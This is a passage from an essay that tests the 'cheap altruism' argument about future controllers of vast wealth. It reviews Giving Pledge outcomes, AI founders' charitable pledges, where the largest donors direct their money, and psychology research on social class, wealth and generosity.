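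A donor who trusts no charity's judgement can also send money straight to poor people through GiveDirectly, which transfers it by mobile phone. Pollard describes how the group has been preparing for larger donations, including by arranging a bigger supply of phones, at about $15 each, because some recipients had none. Such problems limit how fast donors can spend well, but they hardly explain lifetime giving of under 1%. Musk reported spending about an hour a week on his foundation, so he has not put much time into solving them.

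Superintelligent advisers would make it far easier for controllers to learn what their gifts achieve. If donors now hold back because this is difficult, giving should rise a great deal once they have such help. Scott's record, however, suggests that unwillingness to give is the larger obstacle.

### Fifteen years of the Giving Pledge

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers publicly promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. No court can enforce the promise, so it offers a test of whether rich people who say they want to give will do so when they can easily afford it.

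A signer who wanted to give away half his fortune steadily during his lifetime would have to give half of its returns every year. Billionaires in general give perhaps a tenth of theirs. In 2025, fifteen years after the Pledge began, Soros was the only person on the Forbes list who had given away more than half of his fortune. The philanthropist Lynn Schusterman came next at just over 45%, then Scott, who signed in 2019 and had given more than $19 billion, as Fortune (2025) reports.

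Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. His foundation gave roughly $1.4 billion from 2021 to 2024, while his fortune grew by hundreds of billions. He could still keep his word through his will. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'*, reports that the investor Peter Thiel has called the Pledge an "Epstein-adjacent fake boomer club". The article's title comes from Andrew Carnegie, who thought a rich man should give away his surplus while alive. The Pledge is less strict, since it lets a signer keep everything until death and then leave half to his family.

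SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy* calls it a mystery that so many ultra-wealthy people give far less than they say they hope to. A possible explanation, based on the earlier models, is that signing a pledge costs nothing and satisfies a wish to be generous, and a person can sincerely hold that wish even if it never outweighs the next use he has for his money. Greenblatt suggests that AI systems might neglect a small motive to be kind because any task takes attention, and the same reason would fit a signer who is busy running four companies.

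The signers of the Giving Pledge chose to make a promise that most billionaires didn't, so they should be more generous than rich people in general. Yet after fifteen years, only one person on the Forbes list had given away half their wealth. Unless the signers give away the rest of what they promised in their wills, announced intentions are weak evidence of what future controllers will do.

### Fortunes made from AI

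For people who expect AI companies or their owners to control much of the future, those owners are a closer group to study than the rich in general. The largest promises come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That percentage is eight times what Alexander assumed in his joke about free moons, and the dollar amount is more than a third of everything the Forbes 400 had given by 2025.

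If the founders keep their promise, they will have given away a larger share of their wealth than almost anyone on the Forbes list. They would still have about $4 billion each on average, so keeping it would require no material sacrifice. This makes the promise a good test of the cheap altruism argument.

The company's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also can't yet sell most of their shares, because of restrictions that may last up to a year after the company's share offering.

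Employees and the company have made separate commitments, some of them firmer. About half the staff take part in a scheme in which Anthropic adds one to three shares for each share an employee pledges. TechCrunch put the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion. The company has also moved 5% of its stock, about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns, but it has not announced when the fund will pay anything out. Payments so far are small. For example, Anthropic has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area through 2027, and the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other groups.

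These donors may do better than earlier ones. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, became friends as students while discussing which charities do the most good. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that people enriched by AI sense both danger and promise, which should make them act sooner. But earlier founders also made ambitious promises, and Soskis finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

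When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and held a large stake in it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year. The grants came to 0.025% of the stake. A 5% payout, the rate private foundations must generally meet, would have been more than $8 billion.

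Giving has since picked up. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. The approved grants equal 0.6% of its stake, about the same fraction that Balkir and colleagues found the 400 richest Americans giving each year. The foundation has no family to provide for and no luxuries to buy. But like the founders, it may not want to sell its shares quickly, and it also needs them to keep control of OpenAI.

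## Which causes the rich fund

Premise 5 says that secure people come to care about everyone, so where a gift goes matters as much as how big it is. An impartial donor would consider who is worst off and how much good another dollar would do them. He wouldn't favour people because they lived nearby, because he had met them, or because they had a disease that had killed someone in his family. He would probably give to people far poorer than anyone he knows. Charity evaluators estimate that the best malaria programmes save a child's life for roughly $5,000, and very few gifts of that size do as much good in a rich country.

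If most large gifts go to places where the donors live, studied or were treated, need is unlikely to be the main reason. A single gift to a local hospital doesn't prove that the donor is parochial, since the hospital may have an unusually good use for the money.

### Where the largest gifts go

Each year the Chronicle of Philanthropy, a trade publication, ranks the 50 biggest donors in the United States. In 2025 these donors gave $22.4 billion. Foundations received $12 billion of this (54%), higher education $2.5 billion (11%) and hospitals and other medical centres $1.2 billion (5%), according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Bloomberg again named top philanthropist, despite being outspent by Dells and Scott*. Butler Eagle's *Michael Bloomberg, biggest donor of 2025, tops Philanthropy 50 list* (2026) groups some of the same donations by cause. Science and technology received more than $3 billion,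 most of it from Paul Allen's estate, and athletics received $871 million, including two gifts of $300 million each to university sports.

*Philanthropy 50* (Di Mento, 2026) lists a top cause for each donor. It has 51 entries because several donors tied for last place, and for 15 of them the top cause is "various". Of the other 36, ten put health or medical research first, seven higher education, four financial aid and four athletics. One put the arts first, one put malnutrition first, and none put religion or animals first.

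More than half of the money has so far gone only to foundations, often the donors' own, so who finally receives it depends on what foundations support. Nonprofit Quarterly (2018) reports that in 2015 the thousand largest American funders spent 28.4% of their $32.6 billion in grants on work outside the country. The Gates Foundation probably supplied about half of that. Devex's *Growing number of big U.S. funders based on the West Coast* reports that it accounted for 51% of American foundations' giving abroad from 2011 to 2015, and 80% of their giving to international health. The other large foundations would then have sent roughly a sixth of their money abroad.

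Money that leaves the country doesn't always go where people are poorest either. The Council on Foundations' *Advancing Locally Led Development* covers American foundations that gave directly to foreign organisations between 2016 and 2019. Almost half of them funded only groups in a set of mostly rich countries that included Canada, Japan and most of Europe.

### How ordinary donors compare

Blaming wealth for a bias everyone has would be unfair. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) covers gifts from all donors, including companies, foundations and the rich.

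| Type of recipient | Amount in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | $151.6 billion | 23% |
| Human services | $99.5 billion | 15% |
| Education | $92.0 billion | 14% |
| Grantmaking foundations | $79.1 billion | 12% |
| Public-society benefit (civic groups, for example) | $72.1 billion | 11% |
| Health | $61.4 billion | 9% |
| International affairs | $33.0 billion | 5% |
| Arts, culture and humanities | $27.3 billion | 4% |
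| Environment and animals | $24.6 billion | 4% |

Religion receives by far the largest share of donations. Congregations spend most of what they collect on their own clergy, buildings and services, so much of ordinary giving stays within the donor's own congregation. International affairs receives only 5%, though the Center for Global Development points out that the government spends an even smaller share of its budget on it.

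A Google.org and Indiana University study of donations made in 2005 allows a more direct comparison. The figures in GiveWell's *A bit more detail on individual giving* (2008) imply that households with incomes under $100,000 gave about 36% of their donations to the needs of the poor, while households with incomes of $1 million or more gave about 22%. The shares for gifts made specifically to help people meet basic needs were 10% and 4%.

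The gap may be smaller than it looks. Most of the 36% reached the poor indirectly, for instance through churches that run food programmes, and the researchers had to estimate the amount. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *31% of Donations by Individuals Benefit the Poor, Study Finds* notes that the researchers also left out donations to foundations, so the figures exclude anything Bill Gates gave to his own foundation that year.

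People who are merely well off support much the same causes as everyone else. Bank of America's *Navigating change with purpose* surveyed affluent households with a median net worth of about $2 million. In 2024, 39% of their donations went to religious organisations, 16% to basic needs and 14% to higher education. Religion seems to matter less to the richest donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *America's Top Donors* (2003) counted the recipients of the biggest donors' gifts and found 45 colleges, 20 hospitals, six international organisations and two religious groups. The very rich appear to favour universities over religious groups, but that brings the money no closer to the people who need it most.

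The need for aid abroad rose suddenly in 2025, when the Trump administration defunded USAID, the main American aid agency. Some scholars wondered whether rich donors would replace part of the money. Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle (2026), in *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year*, identify only one case on the Chronicle's list where a donor clearly made foreign aid a high priority. Jeff Bezos's parents, whose top cause was malnutrition, pledged up to $500 million to UNICEF. Other Americans hardly responded either. Giving to international affairs rose by 1.4% after inflation, compared with 8.9% for education. Donors may need longer than a year to react.

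Animals and future generations fare worse than foreigners. The 4% for the environment and animals includes parks, wildlife and pets. Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares such charities, has estimated that about 1% of American donations to animal charities goes to groups working solely on farmed animals, which make up more than 99% of the animals used in the United States. Future generations have no category. The closest is work on climate change, which also helps people alive now. *The State of Global Giving by U.S. Foundations* (2022), from the Council on Foundations, found that the thousand largest foundations spent nearly $1.8 billion on it from 2016 to 2019, or about $450 million a year. Bezos has since promised $10 billion over ten years, more than twice as much per year.

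### Why donors favour what is near

For *Why the Wealthy Give* (1995), the sociologist Francie Ostrower interviewed nearly a hundred rich donors in and around New York. They tended to give most to organisations they were already involved in, often as board members. A seat on the board of a famous museum or university confirmed their standing among people they respected. They also raised money by asking each other to give. Ostrower concluded that philanthropy was part of how the elite lived as a class, and that helping the poor was only a small part of that philanthropy.

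The donors of 2025 behaved similarly. More than 35 of the 51 had long relationships with the charities that received most of their money, often lasting five to ten years or more, according to the Butler Eagle. James Anderson and his wife gave $50 million to the university he had attended. Robert and Karen Hale gave $100 million to the children's hospital in Boston and nearly all their other donations to nearby groups.

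Many other gifts go toward diseases that have affected the donor's family. Jon and Mindy Gray fund research on cancers linked to mutations in the BRCA genes, because Mindy's sister died of one at 44. Giving from such partial motives may still help strangers, since a treatment discovered in New York can work just as well in Lagos. Gifts to an athletics department don't have this wider benefit. The breakdown by cause therefore probably makes medical giving look more parochial than its effects are.

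Prestige draws money towards institutions that already have plenty. The researcher Gary Tobin suggested in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Most Big Gifts Benefit a Handful of Large Charities, Study Finds* that donors trust large, famous organisations to use a gift as intended. Recognition also attracts gifts. Lake (2026) reports in *MacKenzie Scott's gifts come with no strings* that the four biggest gifts to democracy programmes between 2021 and 2025, totalling $189 million, went to university institutes named after the donors.

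Control is another factor in where the rich give. The ten largest gifts in 25 years of the Chronicle's list all went to foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tracking a Quarter Century of Giving* (2025). Marc Benioff, who co-founded the software company Salesforce, has avoided setting one up because even a foundation would limit his control. He likes having "no board of directors, no CEO to discuss this with".

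The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power. A donor turns private wealth into influence over public life, voters cannot remove him, and taxpayers cover part of the cost. One of his examples is parents in rich Californian school districts, who raise money for their own children's public schools and deduct their donations as charity. Reich thinks foundations can be useful because they can fund long experiments that no politician or company would risk. But nothing obliges them to do so, and a controller would be even less accountable to the people he was helping.

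Tax law plays a limited part in this. Americans generally can't deduct gifts made directly to foreign charities, which tilts giving towards home. But they can deduct gifts to American charities that work abroad, and a gift for malaria nets gets the same deduction as an equal gift for a stadium.

### Whether better information would move the money

Mindy Gray defends giving to causes the donor feels attached to: "You should not be doing this work in areas that don't move you." She argues partly that donors might not give at all without that attachment. She also argues that attached donors know more about their causes, a point other donors stress more. Someone who has watched a hospital for ten years can spot waste that a stranger would miss.

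Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to the public schools of Newark, New Jersey, is some evidence for this. He had no real ties to the city, and the gift became controversial. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, thinks it may have led other donors to rethink the habit of imposing plans from above.

But the advantage of local knowledge is limited. Suppose knowing a hospital well doubles the good each dollar does there, but another cause does fifty times as much good per dollar as the hospital would without that knowledge. A donor who stays with the hospital gives up 96% of the good he could have done. Donors can also rely on other people's knowledge, as Buffett did when he gave more than $47 billion to the Gates Foundation without needing to study vaccines himself. And donors rarely come to know a place by looking for need. They usually know a university, for example,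 because they went there.

Future controllers will presumably have excellent advice, which should cure parochial giving if its main cause is ignorance rather than attachment. Experiments with ordinary donors suggest that both causes play a part.

In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public to compare charities that help the world's poor. Respondents guessed that the best charities do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the average one, while experts estimated about 100 times as much. People who learned of the large difference gave more to the best charity and less to an average one. Such information can therefore change where people give, though Forethought may be right that it rarely changes how much they give.

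All of those charities helped the global poor, however, and people are much less willing to switch causes. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (2018), Jonathan Berman, Alixandra Barasch and colleagues gave people effectiveness ratings that were easy to compare, but many still chose a less effective charity because they preferred its cause. The same ratings had much more influence when people chose investments or distributed aid on behalf of an organisation. People seem to treat their own donations as a matter of taste. A controller might therefore look harder at results if he thought of himself as a trustee of the galaxies than if he thought of them as his to give away.

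For *The effect of effectiveness* (2017), Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood added scientific evidence of a programme's results to some of the appeals that Freedom from Hunger, an American charity, mailed to past supporters. On average, the evidence made no difference to donations. People who had previously given larger amounts gave more when they saw it, but those who had given smaller amounts gave less. This is mildly encouraging about bigger donors, although "larger" here meant about $100 or more.

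Donors are more flexible when they don't have to give up a favourite charity. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023), Caviola and Joshua Greene let people split a donation between a charity they chose and one that experts considered highly effective. The option increased the money going to the effective charities by 76%. This supports the weak conclusion more than the strong one, because someone who splits donations may never become impartial, but under enough abundance the share that goes to strangers could still provide for all of them.

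### Donors who look further

A few very large donors come close to impartiality, at least towards people now alive. The Gates Foundation says it works from the principle that every life has equal value, and its spending largely follows this principle. It accounted for 44% of American foundations' giving abroad from 2016 to 2019, and health was the largest purpose of that giving. Gates is also a fairly good case for premise 5, because he turned to global health after he became rich, partly because of a newspaper article about children dying of diarrhoea. But other billionaires had access to the same news, and the foundation's dominance in this field shows how few of them did anything comparable.

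Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz went further. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gives on the advice of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), whose staff choose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how much others already spend on it, and how much good additional money would do. They have chosen malaria and lead poisoning, but also the treatment of farmed chickens and risks that could kill most of humanity. Hardly any other large funder takes animals and future people this seriously.

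MacKenzie Scott gives up the control that most rich donors keep, and most of her recipients had no earlier connection to her. Yet she doesn't seem to choose them by comparing how much good each dollar does. Most of them work in the United States, on issues like housing and disaster recovery. Lake reports that Scott traces much of her giving to small kindnesses she received, including $1,000 from a college roommate that kept her from dropping out. Her example shows that a donor can be very generous and free of the usual vanity while still favouring her own country.

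The new AI fortunes may create more impartial donors. International Health Policies' *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) says that many of their owners are drawn to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, and that global health will probably benefit. The $112 billion that Anthropic's founders have pledged is more than three times what all Americans gave to international affairs in 2025. If they spent most of it on the world's poorest people, or on animals, the totals in this section would be very different.

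Such giving would still be weak evidence for premise 5. Several of these people held impartial views long before they had any money, and some went into AI because of those views, so their giving would not show that becoming rich and secure makes people impartial.

Abundance might also help strangers because many parochial causes can use only a limited amount. Eight of the ten biggest donors on the 2025 list have "various" as their top cause, compared with seven of the other 41, perhaps because few hospitals or colleges could use a billion dollars every year. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $1 billion to Johns Hopkins, his old university, in 2024, and $4.3 billion to causes from the arts to public health the year after. A controller who loved his university would run out of things to buy for it long before he had used up a galaxy's resources, and the remainder could go to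 people he cared about less. But the nationalist in the earlier model could always pay for more compatriots, which would leave nothing for strangers.

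## Studies of whether wealth makes people more generous

Donation records can't show whether money changes people. Whether a founder gives away 1% of his fortune or much more, he may have been just as stingy or generous before he was rich. Since 2010 psychologists and economists have tried to find out, first by comparing people of different social classes and later by giving people money. They mostly study prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that help others, such as donating, volunteering or sharing a small prize with a stranger. Social class here means income, education and job prestige, or sometimes just where people think they rank.

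### The early experiments

Piff, Kraus and colleagues started the dispute with *Having Less, Giving More* (2010), a set of four studies in which lower-class people were kinder. They gave a stranger more points in a dictator game, where one player divides the points and the other must accept the split. They also sent more points to a stranger in a trust game, favoured giving a larger share of one's salary to charity, and gave up more time to help a lab partner who had arrived late. Piff and his co-authors argued that people with little money and little control over their lives often need help, so they pay closer attention to others and feel more compassion for them. If that is right, abundance could make controllers less kind by removing their need for other people's help.

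*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) added seven studies of cheating and rule-breaking. Drivers of high-status cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles at a junction. People who were of higher class, or whom the researchers had led to feel that they were, took more sweets from a jar meant for children, over-reported dice rolls to win money and were more willing to lie in a negotiation.

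The samples were small, with 81 to 155 people in the 2010 studies and 90 to 274 in the later ones. Studies of that size often miss real effects, so seven successes in a row are suspicious. Gregory Francis calculated that if the effects were as large as reported, the chance of all seven studies detecting them was about 2%. He suspected publication bias, the tendency for failed studies to stay unpublished.

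In *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017) repeated the seventh cheating study four times, with more people than the original (941 in total). Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social standing and said how likely they were to do a dozen dishonest things, such as taking office supplies for personal use. People who placed themselves higher did not report being more likely to act dishonestly in any of the four samples, and in one they reported being less likely. The replications also did not reproduce the original finding that the gap between the classes disappeared once people listed the benefits of greed.

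Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, tested 35 claims about class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India, after asking the original researchers to review their plans. One test repeated the negotiation study. Participants imagined hiring for a post that would disappear in six months. The candidate wanted a long-term job, and participants said how likely they were to hide that the post was temporary. Higher-class people said they were slightly less likely to hide it in every country except Switzerland, where there was no clear difference.

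Higher-class people scored higher on entitlement and narcissism in three of the four countries, but on most measures of class they also reported more compassion. Batruch and colleagues conclude that higher-class people are more concerned with both themselves and others, and suggest that money, stability and status make it safe to be open towards other people. This would support premise 5, but the evidence is self-reported, and people of high status tend to describe themselves favourably.

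### Large surveys

Some of the early samples included only students, who differ little in class. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, used large representative surveys from Germany, the United States and many other countries. In eight studies, some with more than 30,000 people, they found mostly the opposite of what Piff and his colleagues had reported. Higher-class people were more likely to donate, gave a larger percentage of their income, volunteered more and helped more in everyday situations. In a trust game with 1,421 players, they were also more trusting and more trustworthy towards strangers. The size of the difference varied between countries and kinds of behaviour, but the studies never showed lower-class people to be more prosocial overall.

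They also explained why earlier surveys had seemed to show that poor Americans give more. In 2007, donors with an average income of about $10,500 gave 4.3% of it to charity, while donors with an average income of about $158,000 gave 2.1%. These figures leave out everyone who gave nothing, and poor households are less likely to give at all. If, for example, 30% of the poor households and 80% of the rich ones had donated, the average across all households would have been 1.3% of income for the poor and 1.7% for the rich.

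### How large the difference is

*Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2025) combined 471 studies from 60 societies, with 2.34 million participants. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065. The correlation was 0.079 for acts that required people to give up money, time or effort, and 0.039 for intentions alone. This fits the idea that rich and poor people want to help about equally but rich people are more able to.

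A correlation of 0.065 means that class accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in how much people help (0.065 squared). If one picked two people at random, the one of higher class would be more helpful about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if class made no difference. Results also vary widely between studies. According to *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*, 90% of comparable studies should find a correlation between −0.13 and 0.26, so some populations or situations may well show the pattern that Piff and his colleagues reported.

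Small effects can add up over a large range, and controllers would be far richer than anyone in these studies. Suppose that each standard deviation, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average, multiplies income by 2.5. Someone with a million times the average income would be 15 standard deviations above average. The correlation for income alone is 0.061, so if the relationship stayed linear, that person would be about 0.9 standard deviations more prosocial than average. Nearly one person in five is already that prosocial. Even under this favorable assumption, vast wealth would make an average person fairly helpful, and fairly helpful people today do not give away most of what they have.

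The true effect may be smaller, because most of the data come from people reporting on behaviour instead of researchers observing it. The correlation with income was 0.104 for reported behaviour but only 0.016 for observed behaviour, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Boasting can't be the whole explanation, since reports from parents, teachers and colleagues gave nearly the same correlation as people's reports about themselves. The kind of act may matter too, since the correlation was 0.008 in laboratory games and 0.086 for everyday helping such as donating and volunteering. The two explanations are hard to separate, because researchers usually watch people play games but have to ask them about their donations.

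In laboratory games that relied on people's own sense of their rank, the correlation was −0.020, and among adult students it was close to zero for income, education and perceived rank. When the true effect is near zero, small studies will produce some strong results in both directions, which helps to explain how the dispute arose. Two studies of children playing the dictator game also found opposite results. Chinese children from richer families gave away fewer stickers than those from poorer families, while British children from richer families gave away more.

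The studies are weaker evidence about impartiality than about generosity, since most record how much people help rather than how they choose whom to help. Higher-class people gave more through organisations (0.082) but hardly more to individual strangers (0.015) or family members (0.010), and perhaps slightly less to acquaintances (−0.045). Giving through organisations could mean paying for malaria nets, but it could also mean donating to one's old university.

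### Whether it matters who is watching

Wu and colleagues found that the correlation between social class and prosocial behavior was 0.065 when other people could see the helpful act and only 0.016 when they could not, so higher-class people were hardly more prosocial in private. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial than Those from Lower Social Classes* (2025), from Junhui Wu's institute, discusses possible reasons. People of higher class may care a little more about the reputation they gain from public generosity, or they may have learned to deal with people outside their own group. The paper cautions that only a few studies have compared public and private acts.

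An earlier American study of 363 people found that lower-class people were more generous in private and higher-class people were more generous in public. Batruch and colleagues repeated the experiment in their four countries, having each participant divide ten raffle tickets with a stranger twice, once anonymously and once with their name and city attached. Being identified made no more difference to higher-class people than to lower-class people in any of the countries. These experiments had fewer participants than the rest of the project and could have missed a small effect, so it remains uncertain whether the generosity of the rich depends on others knowing about it.

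If the rich give slightly more than others only to protect their reputations, a sole ruler would have no reason to do the same, because nobody could reward or shame him. Several controllers would still have reputations among themselves, but they might admire each other more for owning many galaxies than for giving generously.

### Whether inequality makes the rich less generous

A world run by a few controllers would probably be far more unequal than any country today. *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous* (Côté, House and Willer, 2015) reports two studies that give reason to worry about this. In the first, the researchers gave a representative sample of Americans raffle tickets that they could share with a stranger. People with high incomes shared less than people with low incomes in the most unequal states, but not in the most equal ones. In the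 second, the researchers told participants that their home state was either very unequal or fairly equal. High earners were less generous than low earners only among those told that inequality was high. The researchers suggested that inequality makes rich people feel entitled to what they have, or afraid of losing it.

This seemed to explain why Piff's American studies and Korndörfer's international ones disagreed. But Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff did not find the same pattern in large surveys from the United States, Germany and a wider set of countries (*No evidence that economic inequality moderates the effect of income on generosity*, 2019). Côté and Willer replied that the evidence was mixed. The later meta-analysis favours Schmukle and his co-authors, since across 230 results the link between income and prosocial behaviour was no weaker in unequal countries than in equal ones.

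Comparing countries can't rule out an effect at extremes that no country has reached, and it doesn't directly test the mechanism Côté proposes. A controller who feared that everyone else wanted a share of his galaxies would lack the security that premise 1 assumes, however much he owned.

### Money and felt connection

In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) argue that both sides of the original dispute are partly right. On their account, money makes people more able to help, while depending on others makes them feel connected and so more willing. Higher-class people have more money but depend on others less, so the two effects work against each other.

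They first reanalysed 245 of the studies that Wu and colleagues had collected. The correlation between class and helping was 0.10 when the helper had no direct contact with the person helped, as in most charitable giving, and 0.03 when there was contact. It was highest, at 0.12, for acts that cost money and involved no contact. Contact therefore removed most of the difference between the classes, but it didn't make lower-class people more helpful than higher-class people on average.

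Next, they used a German survey with 16,368 responses from 8,525 people. Higher-class people were more satisfied with their household income, and people who were more satisfied donated a larger share of it. Lower-class people felt more dependent on outside forces, and people who felt this way spent more time caring for others. The second effect was tiny, about 11 seconds of care per working day for each unit on the researchers' class scale (slightly more than one standard deviation). The measure of dependence is also doubtful, because it reverses people's answers to a single statement, "How my life is going depends on me". Someone who disagrees may feel helpless without feeling close to anyone.

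In one experiment, researchers gave 958 people either $0.50 or $2 to divide with a partner who had nothing. Half of them played the dictator game, in which the partner has to accept the offer. The other half played a version in which the partner could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. This was meant to make the people dividing the money feel dependent on their partner. People with $2 gave more on average than people with $0.50 ($0.68 compared with $0.20), and people who depended on their partner gave more than those who didn't.

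Stark and colleagues count this as evidence that both money and connection make people generous, but neither result strongly supports the cheap altruism argument. People with $2 gave away more money but a smaller share of it, 34% compared with 40%. And anyone whose partner can veto a stingy offer has a selfish reason to make a generous one, whatever he feels.

If their account is correct, wealth might make controllers more generous, because it seems to increase giving most when the giver has no contact with the recipient, and controllers would never meet most of the people they could help. But a controller who depended on no one would also lose whatever kindness comes from needing other people, so any kindness left would have to come from values he held for other reasons.

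### Lost letters and millionaires

Most studies compare people who already differ in class. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* notes that such comparisons can't show that wealth causes the difference in generosity, and that most of them come from rich Western countries. They also include few rich people.

In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) observed what people did instead of relying on what they said about themselves. They chose rich and poor households in a Dutch city by home value and delivered letters to them that were addressed to someone else. The households didn't know they were in an experiment. Some envelopes visibly contained cash, and others contained something of no use to the finder. Rich households were much more likely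 than poor ones to return the letters.

In a 2017 version of the research, the same economists allowed for two effects of poverty: a banknote is worth more to a poor household, and the stress of being poor makes errands easier to forget. They then found no difference in underlying kindness between rich and poor, which is presumably why *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* describes the study as finding no difference in ethical behaviour.

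That result fits the first half of the cheap altruism argument fairly well, since the difference comes from wealth and not from preferences. The households also had little reason to think anyone was watching, so the rich can't have behaved better mainly for show. But returning a letter takes a few minutes and doesn't require the finder to give up anything he owns, which is a much smaller sacrifice than spending a substantial share of one's wealth on others.

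Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), in *Giving behavior of millionaires*, studied much richer people. They gave Dutch bank customers with at least €1 million in their accounts €100 each to divide with another person. When that person had a low income, the millionaires gave away around 70% of the money, compared with about 30% in most dictator games. They gave less to other rich people, so need seems to have affected their choice. They also gave more when the recipient had to accept their offer than when he could reject it, which suggests that complete power over a poorer person did not make them stingy.

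For a millionaire, however, €70 is at most 0.007% of his savings. The study supports the weak conclusion, since it shows that very rich people gave up a trivial amount when they were asked to decide and were paired with a poorer person. It doesn't show what they would do with the rest of their wealth.

### Lottery winners

Studies of lottery winners come closer to showing how wealth affects people, but the best-known ones on social attitudes measured political views rather than giving. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006), in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution*, surveyed several hundred American winners. Those who had won more were more opposed to estate taxes and perhaps slightly less supportive of redistribution in general.

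*Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) followed British people before and after they won the lottery. Winners became more likely to support the Conservatives and to think that ordinary people already got a fair share of the nation's wealth, and larger prizes had larger effects. Most prizes were small, and few winners were rich by the standards of this debate.

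Someone can oppose taxes and still give generously, so these results don't show that winning makes people selfish. They do matter for moral public goods, which many controllers might fund only if a government taxed them all. If growing richer makes people oppose such taxes, abundance could make these goods less likely to be funded.

### Gifts and prizes of different sizes

Two other studies gave people money, or a chance of it, and recorded how much they passed on. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors and could spend it almost however they liked. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers asked half of them to share their decisions on Twitter and the other half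 to keep them private. They expected the public group to give more, but the two groups were about equally generous.

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, told students at a Jesuit university in Spain that they might win €5, €100 or €1,000, without saying how likely this was. They asked the students to make a binding pledge to give part of the prize to charity. The average pledge rose with the prize, from €2.40 to €26 to €220, but fell as a share of it, from 48% to 26% to 22%. The proportion of students who pledged more than half fell from 37% for the €5 prize to 4% for the €1,000 prize, and only 2% pledged the whole €1,000.

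The two studies' findings are more consistent than their titles. The $6,400 includes spending on family and friends, so the donations to charity are most comparable to the students' pledges.

| Money received or promised | Participants | Average share for charity |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | Spanish students | 48% |
| €100 | Spanish students | 26% |
| €1,000 | Spanish students | 22% |
| $10,000 | Adults in seven countries | 17% |

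The comparison is rough, because the groups differed in age and nationality, and the students were pledging money they might never receive. The €100 group took part online during the first week of Spain's lockdown in 2020, while the other two took part in classrooms. Most of the fall in the share given comes between €5 and €100, and the gap between €100 and €1,000 is small enough that chance might explain it. Still, the table provides no evidence that people give a larger share as the sum grows, as controllers would have to do for the strong conclusion to hold.

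The economic model doesn't predict these shares. A student who normally gives nothing to charity must value his own next euro more than a euro for someone else. Another €5 hardly changes how rich he is, so he should keep all of it. The students pledged nearly half, which suggests that people follow a separate rule for windfalls, perhaps that it is decent to share good luck. The adults' 17% is also far above the roughly 2% of national income that Americans give to charity. The adults' money was itself a gift from strangers, which may have encouraged them to pass some of it on.

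Whether a controller thinks he earned his wealth could therefore affect whether he shares it. Someone who regarded a galaxy as luck might share it as the students shared their prizes, but the owner of an AI company might think he had earned it.

None of these experiments gives anyone enough to satisfy every personal want. Even $10,000 leaves most people with bills to pay, and in poorer countries it leaves them with relatives who need help. The experiments also don't fully remove the audience. The people whom Dwyer's team told to keep their spending private knew that the researchers would learn about it, and the students knew that someone would carry out their pledges. Andreoni's team could hide from its subjects because it dealt in small sums, but nobody can secretly give a stranger a fortune and then watch what he does when he believes that no one will know.

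## Studies of how power changes concern for others

Controllers would decide what everybody else gets, and some psychologists think this changes people more than money does. Power in this sense means control over other people's outcomes, so a prison guard on a modest salary has a great deal of it. Status means being respected, and a famous poet can have it without being able to reward or punish anybody. Controllers have power by definition and would probably be rich, but they might be hated rather than respected.

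### Whether power changes people or reveals them

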